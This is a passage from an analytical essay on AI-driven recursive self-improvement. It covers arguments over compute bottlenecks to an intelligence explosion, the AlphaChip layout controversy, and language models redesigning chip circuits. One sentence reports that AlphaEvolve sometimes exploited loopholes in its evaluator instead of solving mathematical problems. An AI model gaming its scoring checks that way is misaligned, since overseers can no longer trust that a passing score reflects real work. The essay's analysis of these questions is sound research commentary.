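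Davidson also argues that research needs compute only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same processors. A sceptic can answer that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, which grow as the models do. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

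The estimates from other industries also imply ceilings that Davidson finds too low, ranging from about twice today's pace to about 100 times. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 times implausible, because unlimited researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. A washing machine factory has few comparable ways to save. This judgement is based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could still maintain that the ceiling is low.

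A commenter on Davidson's note raised a problem for both sides. The ceilings in the table assume that compute and research effort matter equally today. If one slow researcher had all of today's computers, the same formula and starting weights would imply that adding even billions of brilliant colleagues could speed up progress only a few-fold, which is absurd. The ceiling depends on which input is already scarce. At $r = -0.4$, unlimited research effort could multiply the pace by about 316 if compute's starting weight were 0.1, but by only 1.3 if it were 0.9.

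Davidson's best guess is that $r$ lies between −0.2 and 0, so compute would barely slow the early stages of an explosion. The formula supports this for a tenfold increase in research effort, which raises the pace 2.8-fold at $r = -0.2$ and 3.2-fold at $r = 0$. With 1,000 times the effort, which Davidson still counts as early, the difference is already large, with the pace rising 10-fold and 32-fold respectively. With 100,000 times the effort, it rises 20-fold and 316-fold. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. That range overlaps with Erdil's, although the two define the event differently.

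One weakness of the reply about small experiments is that researchers limited to them could miss breakthroughs that pay off only at large scale. Forethought's own *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a conversation between Davidson and James Tillman, discusses such breakthroughs, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In an essay for Forethought on data bottlenecks, Davidson supposes that algorithmic progress would be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This would halve the returns to research and "could very plausibly block" the explosion. In the example above, halving $\lambda$ to 0.375 makes each doubling take about 9% longer than the last.

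Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes how the company tested changes on small models before training its own language model with 65 billion parameters. One change helped at smaller sizes but not at 4 billion parameters, so the team rejected it. Another made no difference at small sizes but began to help at 4 billion. If the team had tested only the smallest models, it would have misjudged both changes.

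The same project also supports Davidson, because a small company greatly reduced the compute it needed without running frontier-sized experiments. The whole project cost $32 million, and together the changes let the company match the coding performance of an earlier open recipe with up to 16 times less compute. Part of that gain came from training data that contained more code, so the 16-fold figure overstates the improvement in the algorithms.

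In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI is dramatically speeding up progress at the leading companies. Those companies have been adding computers at the same time, so we can't infer from their recent pace how fast they would progress with a fixed supply.

### Estimates from AI company data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly, using what AI companies bought as prices changed. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly toward compute. In symbols, with $w$ for the wage, $p$ for the price of compute and $\sigma$ for the elasticity,

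$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, companies raise their ratio of compute to staff by about 2%. Whitfill and Wu fitted the equation to 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

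Their alternative specification replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

$$E = x\,\frac{K}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

$K_{\text{train}}$ is the compute for training the company's models, and $x$ reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run one thousandth the size of the full one is informative enough, $x$ is 1,000. With this change the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements, so more researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

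The two results differ because they account for the growth of models differently. In both, wages made up a falling share of research spending, while compute took a growing share. The price of a unit of compute fell, and companies would be expected to spend a growing share on compute as it got cheaper if it could replace researchers. But models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. When compute is measured in these experiments, its share of spending grew even as it became more expensive, which suggests that companies could not do without it.

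The data can't show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the fitted equation, so the close fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, is not good evidence for the specification. If Davidson is right that near-frontier experiments became scarcer over the decade, the assumption may be false.

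The baseline result is also fragile. Whitfill and Wu argue that if it were correct, controlling for training compute should not have changed the estimate, but it did. When they calculated compute prices differently, the baseline elasticity fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe all their checks as giving similar results, but an elasticity below 1 means that compute and research effort are complements, which limits how far research effort alone can raise the pace of progress. With equal weights on the two inputs, the limit would be around 300 times the starting pace. Using only data from 2020 onward gives an elasticity of 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with the inputs being either complements or substitutes.

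Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, which could measure the elasticity without relying on company purchases. A later theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), cites their work and treats it as an open question whether experimental compute is a bottleneck, but leaves that possibility out of its own model. It studies how AI replaces human researchers, and distinguishes between improvements that get more research from each unit of compute and improvements that reduce the share of tasks only people can do.

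### Where experience fits

The formula has no separate term for experience. One option is to treat experience as something that compute and research effort produce. This suits simulated trials, which need processors, and people or AI systems to write the simulator and choose what to try. A chip-designing agent's immediate lack may still be experience, but the developer can supply it by buying processors or writing better simulators.

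AI software research fits this description especially well. Davidson points out that AI companies have full access to the setting in which their research systems must succeed, since that setting is AI research itself. Researchers test ideas in real training runs rather than simulations. The main gap between trial and reality is size, because a small run may mislead researchers about a large one.

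The other option is to make experience a third input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes some way toward this by adding data to its model alongside compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems. Both kinds of compute help produce better algorithms, while data helps turn algorithms into capable AI. For trials on real equipment, a simple extension of the production function shows what is at stake. Let $X$ be the supply of results from test chips, factory machines and laboratory instruments. With equal weights and $r = -1$,

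$$Y = \frac{3}{1/K + 1/X + 1/L}$$

All three inputs start at 1, which gives a pace of 1. Unlimited research effort alone raises the pace to 1.5. Unlimited compute and research effort together raise it to 3, but no further while $X$ stays fixed. In simulation, $X$ might rise in proportion to $K$, so the ceiling would rise with every new processor. Over several years a company can also buy more equipment, so real trials are a fixed input only in the short run.

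Davidson answers that research effort can reduce the need for experience. Today's models need far more data than people do to learn a skill. A software intelligence explosion could produce a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person, or fewer. Davidson argues that an algorithm developed on digital tasks could still work in the physical world, because learning algorithms transfer well even though trained networks transfer badly. AlphaZero's learning algorithm, for instance, mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Kokotajlo likewise expects AI's inefficient use of data to "melt away" once progress accelerates.

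Davidson then considers how quickly AI could collect the real-world data it still needed. If 1,000 people in the same job recorded their work, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. This is a strong reply for jobs that people already do, because the recordings can all happen at once, but it is weaker for chip testing. A company could send 1,000 test designs to a factory together, but the results would arrive months later, too late to improve any of the designs in that batch.

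A similar problem affects Davidson's claim that data shortages would slow an explosion without stopping its acceleration. In Davidson's example, one step of progress takes four months and the next takes one. If poor data makes every step 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks, so progress still accelerates. But if each step instead required an extra nine months for a new chip, the two steps would take 13 months and 10 months, and no later step could take less than nine.

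This limit applies only to improvements that need results from a new chip. Software research and simulated trials could continue in the meantime.

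## Learning chip layout by trial and error: AlphaChip and the dispute over it

Chip layout provides the oldest evidence that an AI system can get better at designing chips through its own trials. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) introduced the Google system now called AlphaChip. They already expected advances in hardware and AI to speed each other up.

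*Nature* published a revised account in June 2021, and researchers have argued about it since. Most of the argument is about whether AlphaChip's layouts are better than those of other tools. The more important claim for recursive self-improvement is that training on more chip designs helps AlphaChip produce better layouts for a new design in less time.

### How AlphaChip places a block

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores, and lay out each separately. A block of Google's TPU can contain a few hundred macros, which are mostly memories, and millions of standard cells. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) concentrate on the macros, because standard cells are so small that older mathematical methods can treat them as points and place them well.

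AlphaChip starts by representing the netlist as a graph. Each macro is a node. A separate program groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters, which are also nodes. An edge connects two nodes if a signal can get from one to the other through at most four registers, the circuit's storage elements. The edge has a weight of 1 if there are no registers on the way, and each register halves the weight.

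The system then divides the block's surface into a grid, averaging about 30 rows and 30 columns, and places the macros one at a time from largest to smallest. At each step a neural network, called the policy network, gives every grid cell a probability. A mask rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense, and the system picks one of the remaining cells at random according to the probabilities. After the last macro is placed, a simpler program places the clusters of standard cells. It treats connections as springs that pull nodes together and pushes overlapping nodes apart.

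Only then does the system receive a reward:

$$R = -W - \lambda C - \gamma D$$

$W$ is an estimate of total wirelength. $C$ is congestion, the share of wiring capacity in use, averaged over the most crowded tenth of the grid. $D$ is density, which measures how tightly the components pack. Both weights, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, were 0.01 in the *Nature* experiments. The reward is a proxy for the output of a commercial layout tool, which Mirhoseini and colleagues regard as the true reward. Such a tool can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout, and the system needs tens of thousands of examples, so the proxy is meant to take milliseconds.

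Another network helps AlphaChip recognise similar situations on different chips. It describes each node with 32 numbers and repeatedly updates them using the numbers of the node's neighbours, so a memory's numbers come to reflect what the memory is connected to. The policy network uses these numbers to choose positions, and a value network uses them to predict the final reward. AlphaChip learns with a version of the learning rule called proximal policy optimisation, which uses the predicted reward as its baseline and limits how much one batch of trials can change the policy.

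### A small placement by hand

Take a grid of three columns and three rows. An input pin P sits in the bottom-left cell, (1, 1). The system has to place two memories, A and B, after which the spring method will place a cluster of logic, C. One net, or electrical connection, joins P to A, and another joins A, B and C. Mirhoseini and colleagues estimate the length of a net from the smallest box that contains all its ends:

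$$\text{length} = (x_{\max} - x_{\min} + 1) + (y_{\max} - y_{\min} + 1)$$

Two trials might go as follows:

| Trial | A | B | C | Net P–A | Net A–B–C | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 11 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 7 |

Neither net can be longer than 6 on this grid, so dividing the total length by 12 gives a wirelength between 0 and 1: about 0.92 for trial 1 and 0.58 for trial 2. If density is 0.5 in both trials, and the most crowded cells use 60% of their wiring capacity in trial 1 and 90% in trial 2, then weights of 0.01 on density and congestion give rewards of about −0.93 and −0.60. If the value network had predicted −0.75 for both, trial 2 did better than predicted, so the update makes trial 2's positions for A and B more likely.

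The system judges both positions by the same number, even if only one was a good choice, so it needs many trials to tell them apart. In this example, it could instead try all 72 ways of placing two memories in nine cells. Trying every layout is impossible for a real block, since there are more than $10^{2,500}$ ways to place 1,000 items on a grid of 1,000 cells.

### Practice on earlier blocks

AlphaChip can start a new block with random weights, or it can train on other blocks first, which is called pre-training. To find a network design that could work on unfamiliar blocks, Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained a network to predict the rewards of 10,000 finished layouts, 2,000 for each of five TPU blocks. The layouts came from different stages of training, so they ranged from poor to good. The team then built this network into the system that generates layouts. For their main results,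 they pre-trained the system for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks. It could then lay out a new block in under a second, or continue training on that block for a few hours, which is called fine-tuning.

The team compared pre-training with training from scratch on four TPU blocks and on Ariane, an open-source processor, always leaving the test block out of the pre-training set. After 12 hours of fine-tuning, the pre-trained system reached a lower placement cost (the reward with its sign reversed) than a system trained from scratch for 24 hours. On Ariane, the system trained from scratch took 48 hours to approach the result the pre-trained one reached in six.

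Another experiment pre-trained systems on 2, 5 and 20 blocks, then tested them on the same unseen TPU block. Those pre-trained on more blocks produced better-scoring layouts, both before fine-tuning and after equal periods of it. The system pre-trained on only two blocks soon began to memorise them, and its layouts of the test block got worse as pre-training went on.

This is the most direct evidence that AlphaChip learns from past designs, but it covers only three amounts of practice and one test block, which came from the same family of chips as the practice blocks. It also measures success by the proxy, so it doesn't show that more practice led to a chip that runs faster or uses less power.

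The *Nature* paper includes final measurements from a commercial tool for five unseen TPU blocks. On all five, the slowest signal path missed its deadline by less in AlphaChip's layout than in the layout by Google's engineers. But on three of them, the total lateness across all signal paths was greater in AlphaChip's layout. One of AlphaChip's layouts was 16% smaller and used 12% less power than the engineers' version, while the other four were within about 4% of the engineers' layouts in both area and power. The paper's description of AlphaChip's layouts as "superior or comparable" seems fair for these five blocks. However, the comparison doesn't include AlphaChip without pre-training, so it doesn't measure how much pre-training contributed.

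### Use in Google's chips

*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that 10 AlphaChip layouts were used in TPU v5e (sent to the factory in August 2020), 15 in v5p (September 2021) and 25 in Trillium (October 2022). It says AlphaChip's share of the blocks rose each time. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip practises on blocks from previous generations before it lays out the current ones, and its average wirelength advantage over the company's engineers has grown with each generation. Google also used seven AlphaChip layouts in its Axion processors, and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek extended the method for its own chips.

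If practice caused the growing advantage, this would be an example, over three rounds, of trials producing a better designer. But other things changed too. Goldie and colleagues say they worked for a long time before the TPU team trusted the layouts, and growing trust would raise the number of layouts used even if AlphaChip had learned nothing. Google's engineers also improved the software around AlphaChip. For one TPU they refined its layouts with a conventional search method, which shortened the wires by about 1%, and they later replaced that step with a faster one. Neither account compares layouts for a new chip generation made with and without practice on the previous one.

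### The 2023 assessment and Google's reply

In the first detailed outside test, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, ran Google's released code on public chip designs and concluded that human experts and simulated annealing both did better. Simulated annealing is a search method from the 1980s that does not learn from earlier chips. It makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros, and keeps every change that improves the layout's score. It also accepts some changes that worsen the score, to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as the search goes on.

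The *Nature* paper had reported the opposite. In Google's tests, annealing ran for 18 hours and used 50% more computing time than AlphaChip, yet its layouts had 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion. Annealing's performance depends heavily on the implementation, including where it starts, which changes it may make and how many it tries. An unpublished 2022 manuscript from inside Google, usually called "Stronger Baselines", had already argued that a properly built version would outperform AlphaChip.

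Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, drew on the manuscript and the San Diego study to conclude that AlphaChip lagged behind human designers, annealing and commercial software. Markov also complained that Google had withheld most of the inputs needed to check its results, and alleged errors serious enough to undermine the integrity of Google's paper. A later version, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024.

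Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. They say Markov's critique did not disclose that he had co-written the "Stronger Baselines" manuscript and held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. They add that a Google committee had declined to publish the manuscript because its experiments didn't support its conclusions. Goldie and colleagues also have interests in the dispute, since they developed AlphaChip and two of them founded Ricursive Intelligence. Markov's critique contains no new experiments, so the technical argument depends mainly on the San Diego tests.

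*Nature* opened an investigation in September 2023 and attached an editor's note to the paper. DatacenterDynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports that an expert who had reviewed the paper retracted a *Nature* commentary praising it. The journal's second review ended in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues say an editor told them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum with more detail about the method. So the journal stands by the paper, but outsiders can't learn from its decision how AlphaChip performs on designs they can inspect.

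Goldie and colleagues have four main objections to the San Diego tests. The most important is that the tests left out pre-training, which they compare to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. The tests also used less computing power than the *Nature* paper, with 26 processes collecting experience instead of 512 and eight graphics processors instead of 16. They say training stopped too early on all four designs for which the San Diego team had published learning curves. Finally, the test designs used 45 and 12 nanometre manufacturing processes, while Google works at 7 nanometres and below, where wires become congested at lower densities.

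The San Diego researchers said they had not pre-trained the system because Google had not released scripts for doing so. Goldie and colleagues answer that pre-training only means running the method on several examples, which the software always allowed. The disagreement became less important in August 2024, when Google released the weights of a system pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks.

### A new test with Google's own weights

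Cheng and colleagues then repeated their study, and a peer-reviewed journal accepted the result, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025. They fine-tuned Google's pre-trained system, doubled the suggested length of training, used 256 processes to collect experience and added designs at 7 nanometres. They kept eight graphics processors because an earlier Google paper had recommended that number. Their proxy cost on the 7-nanometre version of Ariane that Google had published was 0.761, better than Google's own 0.787, which makes it hard to argue that they ran the software badly.

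They also trained AlphaChip from scratch, so their results are an outside test of the claim about learning. The table gives the proxy costs (lower is better) for the two larger designs, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, each at three manufacturing processes. The last column shows how much shorter the finished layout's wires were with pre-training than without it.

| Design and process | From scratch | Pre-trained | Annealing | Wires saved by pre-training |
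|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 1.057 | 0.970 | 0.878 | 31% |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 0.940 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 16% |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 1.044 | 0.908 | 0.808 | 22% |
| MemPool Group, 45 nm | 1.280 | 1.108 | 1.175 | 6% |
| MemPool Group, 12 nm | 1.107 | 0.943 | 0.956 | 10% |
| MemPool Group, 7 nm | training failed | 1.063 | 1.139 | – |

Pre-training helped every time. It lowered the proxy cost by 8–15% and shortened the finished wires, and in one case AlphaChip produced a layout only with pre-training. What AlphaChip learned from Google's TPU blocks therefore carried over to processors that other people had designed, on manufacturing processes that Google doesn't use. Cheng and colleagues emphasize this less than AlphaChip's weaknesses, but it is the best independent support for Google's central claim.

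The results were different for the smaller design, Ariane. At 7 nanometres, nine runs from scratch had an average proxy cost of 0.949, and the pre-trained system reached 0.950. Practice shortened the finished wires by 1–2% at two of the processes and lengthened them by 7% at the third. The systems with and without practice took about equally long to reach a good layout, which conflicts with Google's report of six hours with practice and 48 without on a version of the same processor. Perhaps practice matters mainly for designs too large to learn from scratch in a reasonable time, but nobody has tested this directly. San Diego measured how much results vary from run to run only on Ariane, where the standard deviation was 0.010, far less than the differences in the table.

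The same study's comparisons with other methods are much less favourable to AlphaChip. Across all nine combinations of design and process, annealing had a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six and shorter finished wires in seven, although AlphaChip had smaller total timing violations in most. Human experts did better than AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of the six cases with larger designs, and took less than 12 hours per design. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, counting a graphics processor as ten ordinary ones, while annealing used about 900 and a commercial tool fewer than three. Several people outside the team have replicated the annealing results.

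So AlphaChip can learn from practice and still perform worse than methods that involve no learning. A system that keeps learning may eventually overtake them, but that depends on how much more it improves with further practice, and the published evidence only covers practice on up to 20 blocks.

### Points that remain open

Both sides now agree that AlphaChip doesn't depend much on another tool's rough starting positions for the standard cells. The 2023 assessment had found that AlphaChip's wires were up to 10% shorter with these positions, which suggested that some of its success came from the other tool. Goldie and colleagues removed the positions for one TPU block and saw no loss of quality. When Cheng and colleagues repeated their own test with the newer software, the positions made little difference.

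They disagree about commercial tools. Cheng and colleagues found that a tool from Cadence, another leading vendor, produced the shortest finished wires in eight of nine cases. Goldie and colleagues object that the tool is secret software, released years after their method, and might build on that method. The San Diego team then tried the 2019 version of the Cadence tool, which predates AlphaChip's first publication. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, it produced wires 13% shorter than pre-trained AlphaChip's, but its total timing violations were larger.

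Google has contrary evidence from a blind study in May 2020. Engineers ranked unlabelled layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final measurements, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. It also produced the best layout more often than Google's human experts did. Licence terms stop Google from publishing the comparison with commercial tools, so nobody outside Google can examine the layouts.

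Both sets of results could be right. Google tested AlphaChip on TPU blocks after pre-training it on other TPU blocks, while San Diego tested it on unrelated processors after the same pre-training. If experience helps most with similar designs, AlphaChip could be the best tool inside Google and an ordinary one elsewhere. This explanation fits Google's recommendation, reported in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, that users pre-train on their own blocks.

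The San Diego team tried to follow that advice. It had no company archive to draw on, so it made practice material by flipping a design or shifting its connection points, then pre-trained on the altered copies. On Ariane, this gave worse results than Google's weights at all three processes. On MemPool Group at 45 nanometres, pre-training succeeded with sets of three or four altered copies but failed with all three of the larger sets. The runs were short, and the failed ones might have succeeded with more computing time. Eight versions of one design are also a poor substitute for 20 different designs, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a company with a large archive could achieve.

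### What the system was practising for

Training on a proxy improves chip design only if layouts that score well on the proxy are also good when finished. Cheng and colleagues tested this on 30 layouts of Ariane at 7 nanometres. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs ranked the same way by both measures minus the share ranked in opposite ways. The correlation between proxy cost and finished wirelength was 0.40, so the layout with the better proxy cost also had shorter wires in about 70% of pairs. For total timing violations the correlation was 0.09, which means the two measures agreed on about 55% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

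Goldie and colleagues had criticised an earlier version of this check because it covered a single design on an old process and excluded layouts with a proxy cost above 0.9. The new version uses a modern process, but still covers one design and excludes costs of 1.0 or more. Excluding bad layouts tends to lower a correlation, so the proxy may still distinguish bad layouts from good ones quite well, but not good ones from the best, which would make it adequate for training a beginner but not for improving on an expert.

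Their other reply is that machine learning often succeeds with weak signals, as when language models learn by guessing the next word. This works when the errors are random, because they average out over many examples, but not when the proxy consistently gives worse layouts better scores. The proxy ranked the layouts wrongly on BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, where the human layout had a proxy cost 30% higher than pre-trained AlphaChip's, yet its finished wires were 22% shorter and its total timing violations about a fifth as large. San Diego's version of the proxy weights congestion and density at 0.5 each, so wirelength made up only 7% of AlphaChip's proxy cost on that design, and shortening the wires could do little to improve the score.

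How the software calculates the score seems to be less of a problem. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up that Goldie and Mirhoseini co-wrote, tested shortcuts such as grouping the standard cells and using a coarse grid. These shortcuts saved a lot of time without significantly harming the feedback. But an accurate estimate of congestion can still predict timing poorly.

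Later systems have the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, ran six AI placement methods on 20 circuits and found the final power, performance and area unsatisfactory. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that good layouts also depend on factors such as power delivery, and favours learning the reward from the work of human experts. That could capture what the proxy misses, but it would bring back the reliance on human judgement that Silver and Sutton want agents to outgrow.

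### Why outsiders can't repeat the main experiment

Other researchers have also tried learning from past layouts. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists several successors to AlphaChip, including ChiPFormer, which pre-trains on stored placement data. But Cheng and colleagues note that most such work reports results only on old contest designs and doesn't measure the power, performance and area of the finished layouts. As of November 2025, they knew of no successful reproduction of the *Nature* results published by anyone outside Google. A separate team at Google reproduced the results before the company released the code.

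Google's TPU blocks are trade secrets, so outsiders can get AlphaChip's weights but not the designs it was trained on or the five blocks on which Google compared it with its engineers. Public designs are a poor replacement because fully open ones typically use processes of 28 nanometres or older. Google published its 7-nanometre Ariane design, but without the timing information needed to measure a finished layout. The San Diego researchers had to disguise their 12-nanometre results to protect the manufacturer's secrets, and Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the files behind the San Diego 45-nanometre results without receiving them. The newer study comes with public data and scripts. Chance also makes results hard to reproduce, since one AlphaChip run can succeed and another fail with identical settings on the same machine.

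The missing experiment is to pre-train copies of AlphaChip on, say, 0, 20 and 100 blocks from earlier chips, have each copy lay out the blocks of a newer chip, and measure the finished layouts with a commercial tool. This requires a large archive of modern designs, which only big chip companies have.

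## Language models that redesign circuits: results of 2025 and 2026

AlphaChip arranges the parts of a circuit that engineers have already designed, whereas a language model can change the circuit itself, because engineers describe it in RTL code, which is text. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* (2026) traces the idea to 2020, when researchers trained a version of GPT-2 to write simple logic circuits in Verilog. In 2023, GPT-4 reportedly designed an 8-bit processor. Since 2025, general-purpose models have worked on circuits inside commercial chips, and the companies involved have reported improvements on the work of experienced engineers.

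The models work in a cycle. They propose a change, run the design tools, read the results and try again.

### One change, step by step

*Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, University of California, Los Angeles, 2026) describes a circuit that helps choose which parts of a language model's stored context to read. For each of 32 positions, the circuit multiplies a number $q$ by a lower bound and an upper bound, then keeps the larger product. The design software had given each position two multipliers, 64 in all.

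Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed removing half of the multiplications. The sign of $q$ determines which bound gives the larger product, so the circuit can select the bound first and multiply only once. For example, if the bounds are 2 and 5, the upper bound gives the larger product when $q$ is 3 (15 rather than 6), and the lower bound does when $q$ is −3 (−6 rather than −15).

The agent then checked the proposal on one set of inputs, and a hidden test program tried a wider range, including unusual cases. Layout software fitted the circuit onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The new version used 32 multipliers and reduced the number of general-purpose logic units from 4,868 to 2,228. The delay on its slowest signal path fell from 3.14 to 2.83 nanoseconds, and it needed almost the same number of clock cycles as before.

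In this study, an agent had five rounds of up to an hour each, and each prompt included the results of the previous three rounds. The agent could use these results to correct a change that had failed the tests, or to try something else if a change had passed but the timing report showed that it made the circuit too slow.

Some errors are hard to find by simulation. *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, gives the example of a model that removes a register to save space. The circuit may work perfectly while data flows steadily. But if the next circuit pauses just as new input arrives, the old result may have nowhere to be stored, and the new one overwrites it. Sequential equivalence checking tries to prove that two versions behave alike for every permitted sequence of inputs, even if they store intermediate results differently. On a complicated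 circuit the proof may never finish, but that doesn't mean the circuit is wrong.

### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by evolution. Novikov and colleagues described it in a white paper of the same name. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program, the evaluator, to score each version. AlphaEvolve picks a good version from its database and prompts a language model to edit it, showing the model a few other versions as well. The evaluator scores the result, and AlphaEvolve adds successful versions to the database, where it can pick them for later edits. The original system used two Gemini models, a fast one to generate many ideas and a stronger one for better suggestions. The search improves the program without changing either model's weights.

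Google used AlphaEvolve to try to reduce the area and power of an already heavily optimised TPU circuit for matrix multiplication, without changing what the circuit did. AlphaEvolve found a rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. The TPU designers confirmed that it was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. However, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the synthesis tools used later in the design process found the same saving independently. The finished chip may therefore be no smaller than it would have been without AlphaEvolve, and the white paper gives no figure for the area or power saved.

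The gains in software were clearer. Matrix multiplications on a TPU are too large to do all at once, so a kernel (a small program for one heavy computation) divides them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the tile size that made the kernels 23% faster on average than the rule written by Google's experts. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

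The difference between the two percentages follows from a simple formula. If a kernel accounts for a share $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

$$1 - f + \frac{f}{s}$$

With $s = 1.23$, a total saving of 1% implies that these kernels took up about 5% of Gemini's training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that.

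AlphaEvolve also achieved a speedup of up to 32.5% in a widely used GPU kernel for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each word to the others. The kernel speedups were measured on existing chips, so they don't depend on predictions about future ones. They also complete a small version of the self-improvement loop, since Gemini models helped make Gemini training cheaper.

Later work with AlphaEvolve showed how much its results depend on the evaluator, the program that scores its solutions. In November 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three co-authors reported using it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several, but it sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem.

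### Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits

OpenAI has described larger changes to hardware. It developed Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom, and its engineers began using language models on the design in early 2025. Accounts differ on which model they used first. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report, names GPT-4o, while 雷峰网 names o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. GPT-4o had no such training, so if 凤凰网 is right, even a fairly ordinary chat model could find useful changes to a circuit.

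The models worked on the chip's matrix unit and vector unit, which do most of its arithmetic. The matrix unit handles the large multiplications that make up most of a language model's work. The vector unit handles tasks such as adding up lists of numbers, converting between number formats and calculating special functions. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良 AMDの主力GPU設計で最大14％向上* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the models tried different logic for the same calculation and different ways of dividing it among clock cycles. They found ways to share hardware between operations and to store fewer intermediate results.

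雷峰网 illustrates such choices with a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products. If the circuit adds them one after another, the last addition has to wait for the 14 before it. If it adds them in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, it finishes in four steps. Both versions need 15 adders, but the longest path through the second is much shorter.

The designer also has to decide where to store intermediate results between clock cycles. Registers placed just before the additions must hold sixteen 16-bit products, or 256 bits. Registers placed after two rounds of additions hold only four 18-bit sums, or 72 bits. Moving the registers there saves area, but then the multiplication and both rounds of additions have to fit into the first clock cycle. Synthesis tools normally keep the registers where the RTL code puts them, so a model that rewrites the code can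 try arrangements that the tools would not.

In the matrix unit, one redesigned multiplier occupied about 15% less area after synthesis and took one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder was also about 15% smaller but still took two cycles. A two-cycle multiplier can often start a new calculation every cycle, so the one-cycle version doesn't necessarily produce twice as many results. Its main advantages are that the operation that uses its result can start sooner and the circuit needs fewer registers.

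The design team estimates that the models' changes together reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. These figures exclude the memories and the rest of the chip. If the matrix unit's cells filled 30% of a chip, for example, a 10% reduction would free 3% of the total area. The team could use the freed space for more arithmetic, since about 11% more circuits fit in the same area when each is 10% smaller. OpenAI says the optimised circuits let the team fit more computing performance into the chip on schedule.

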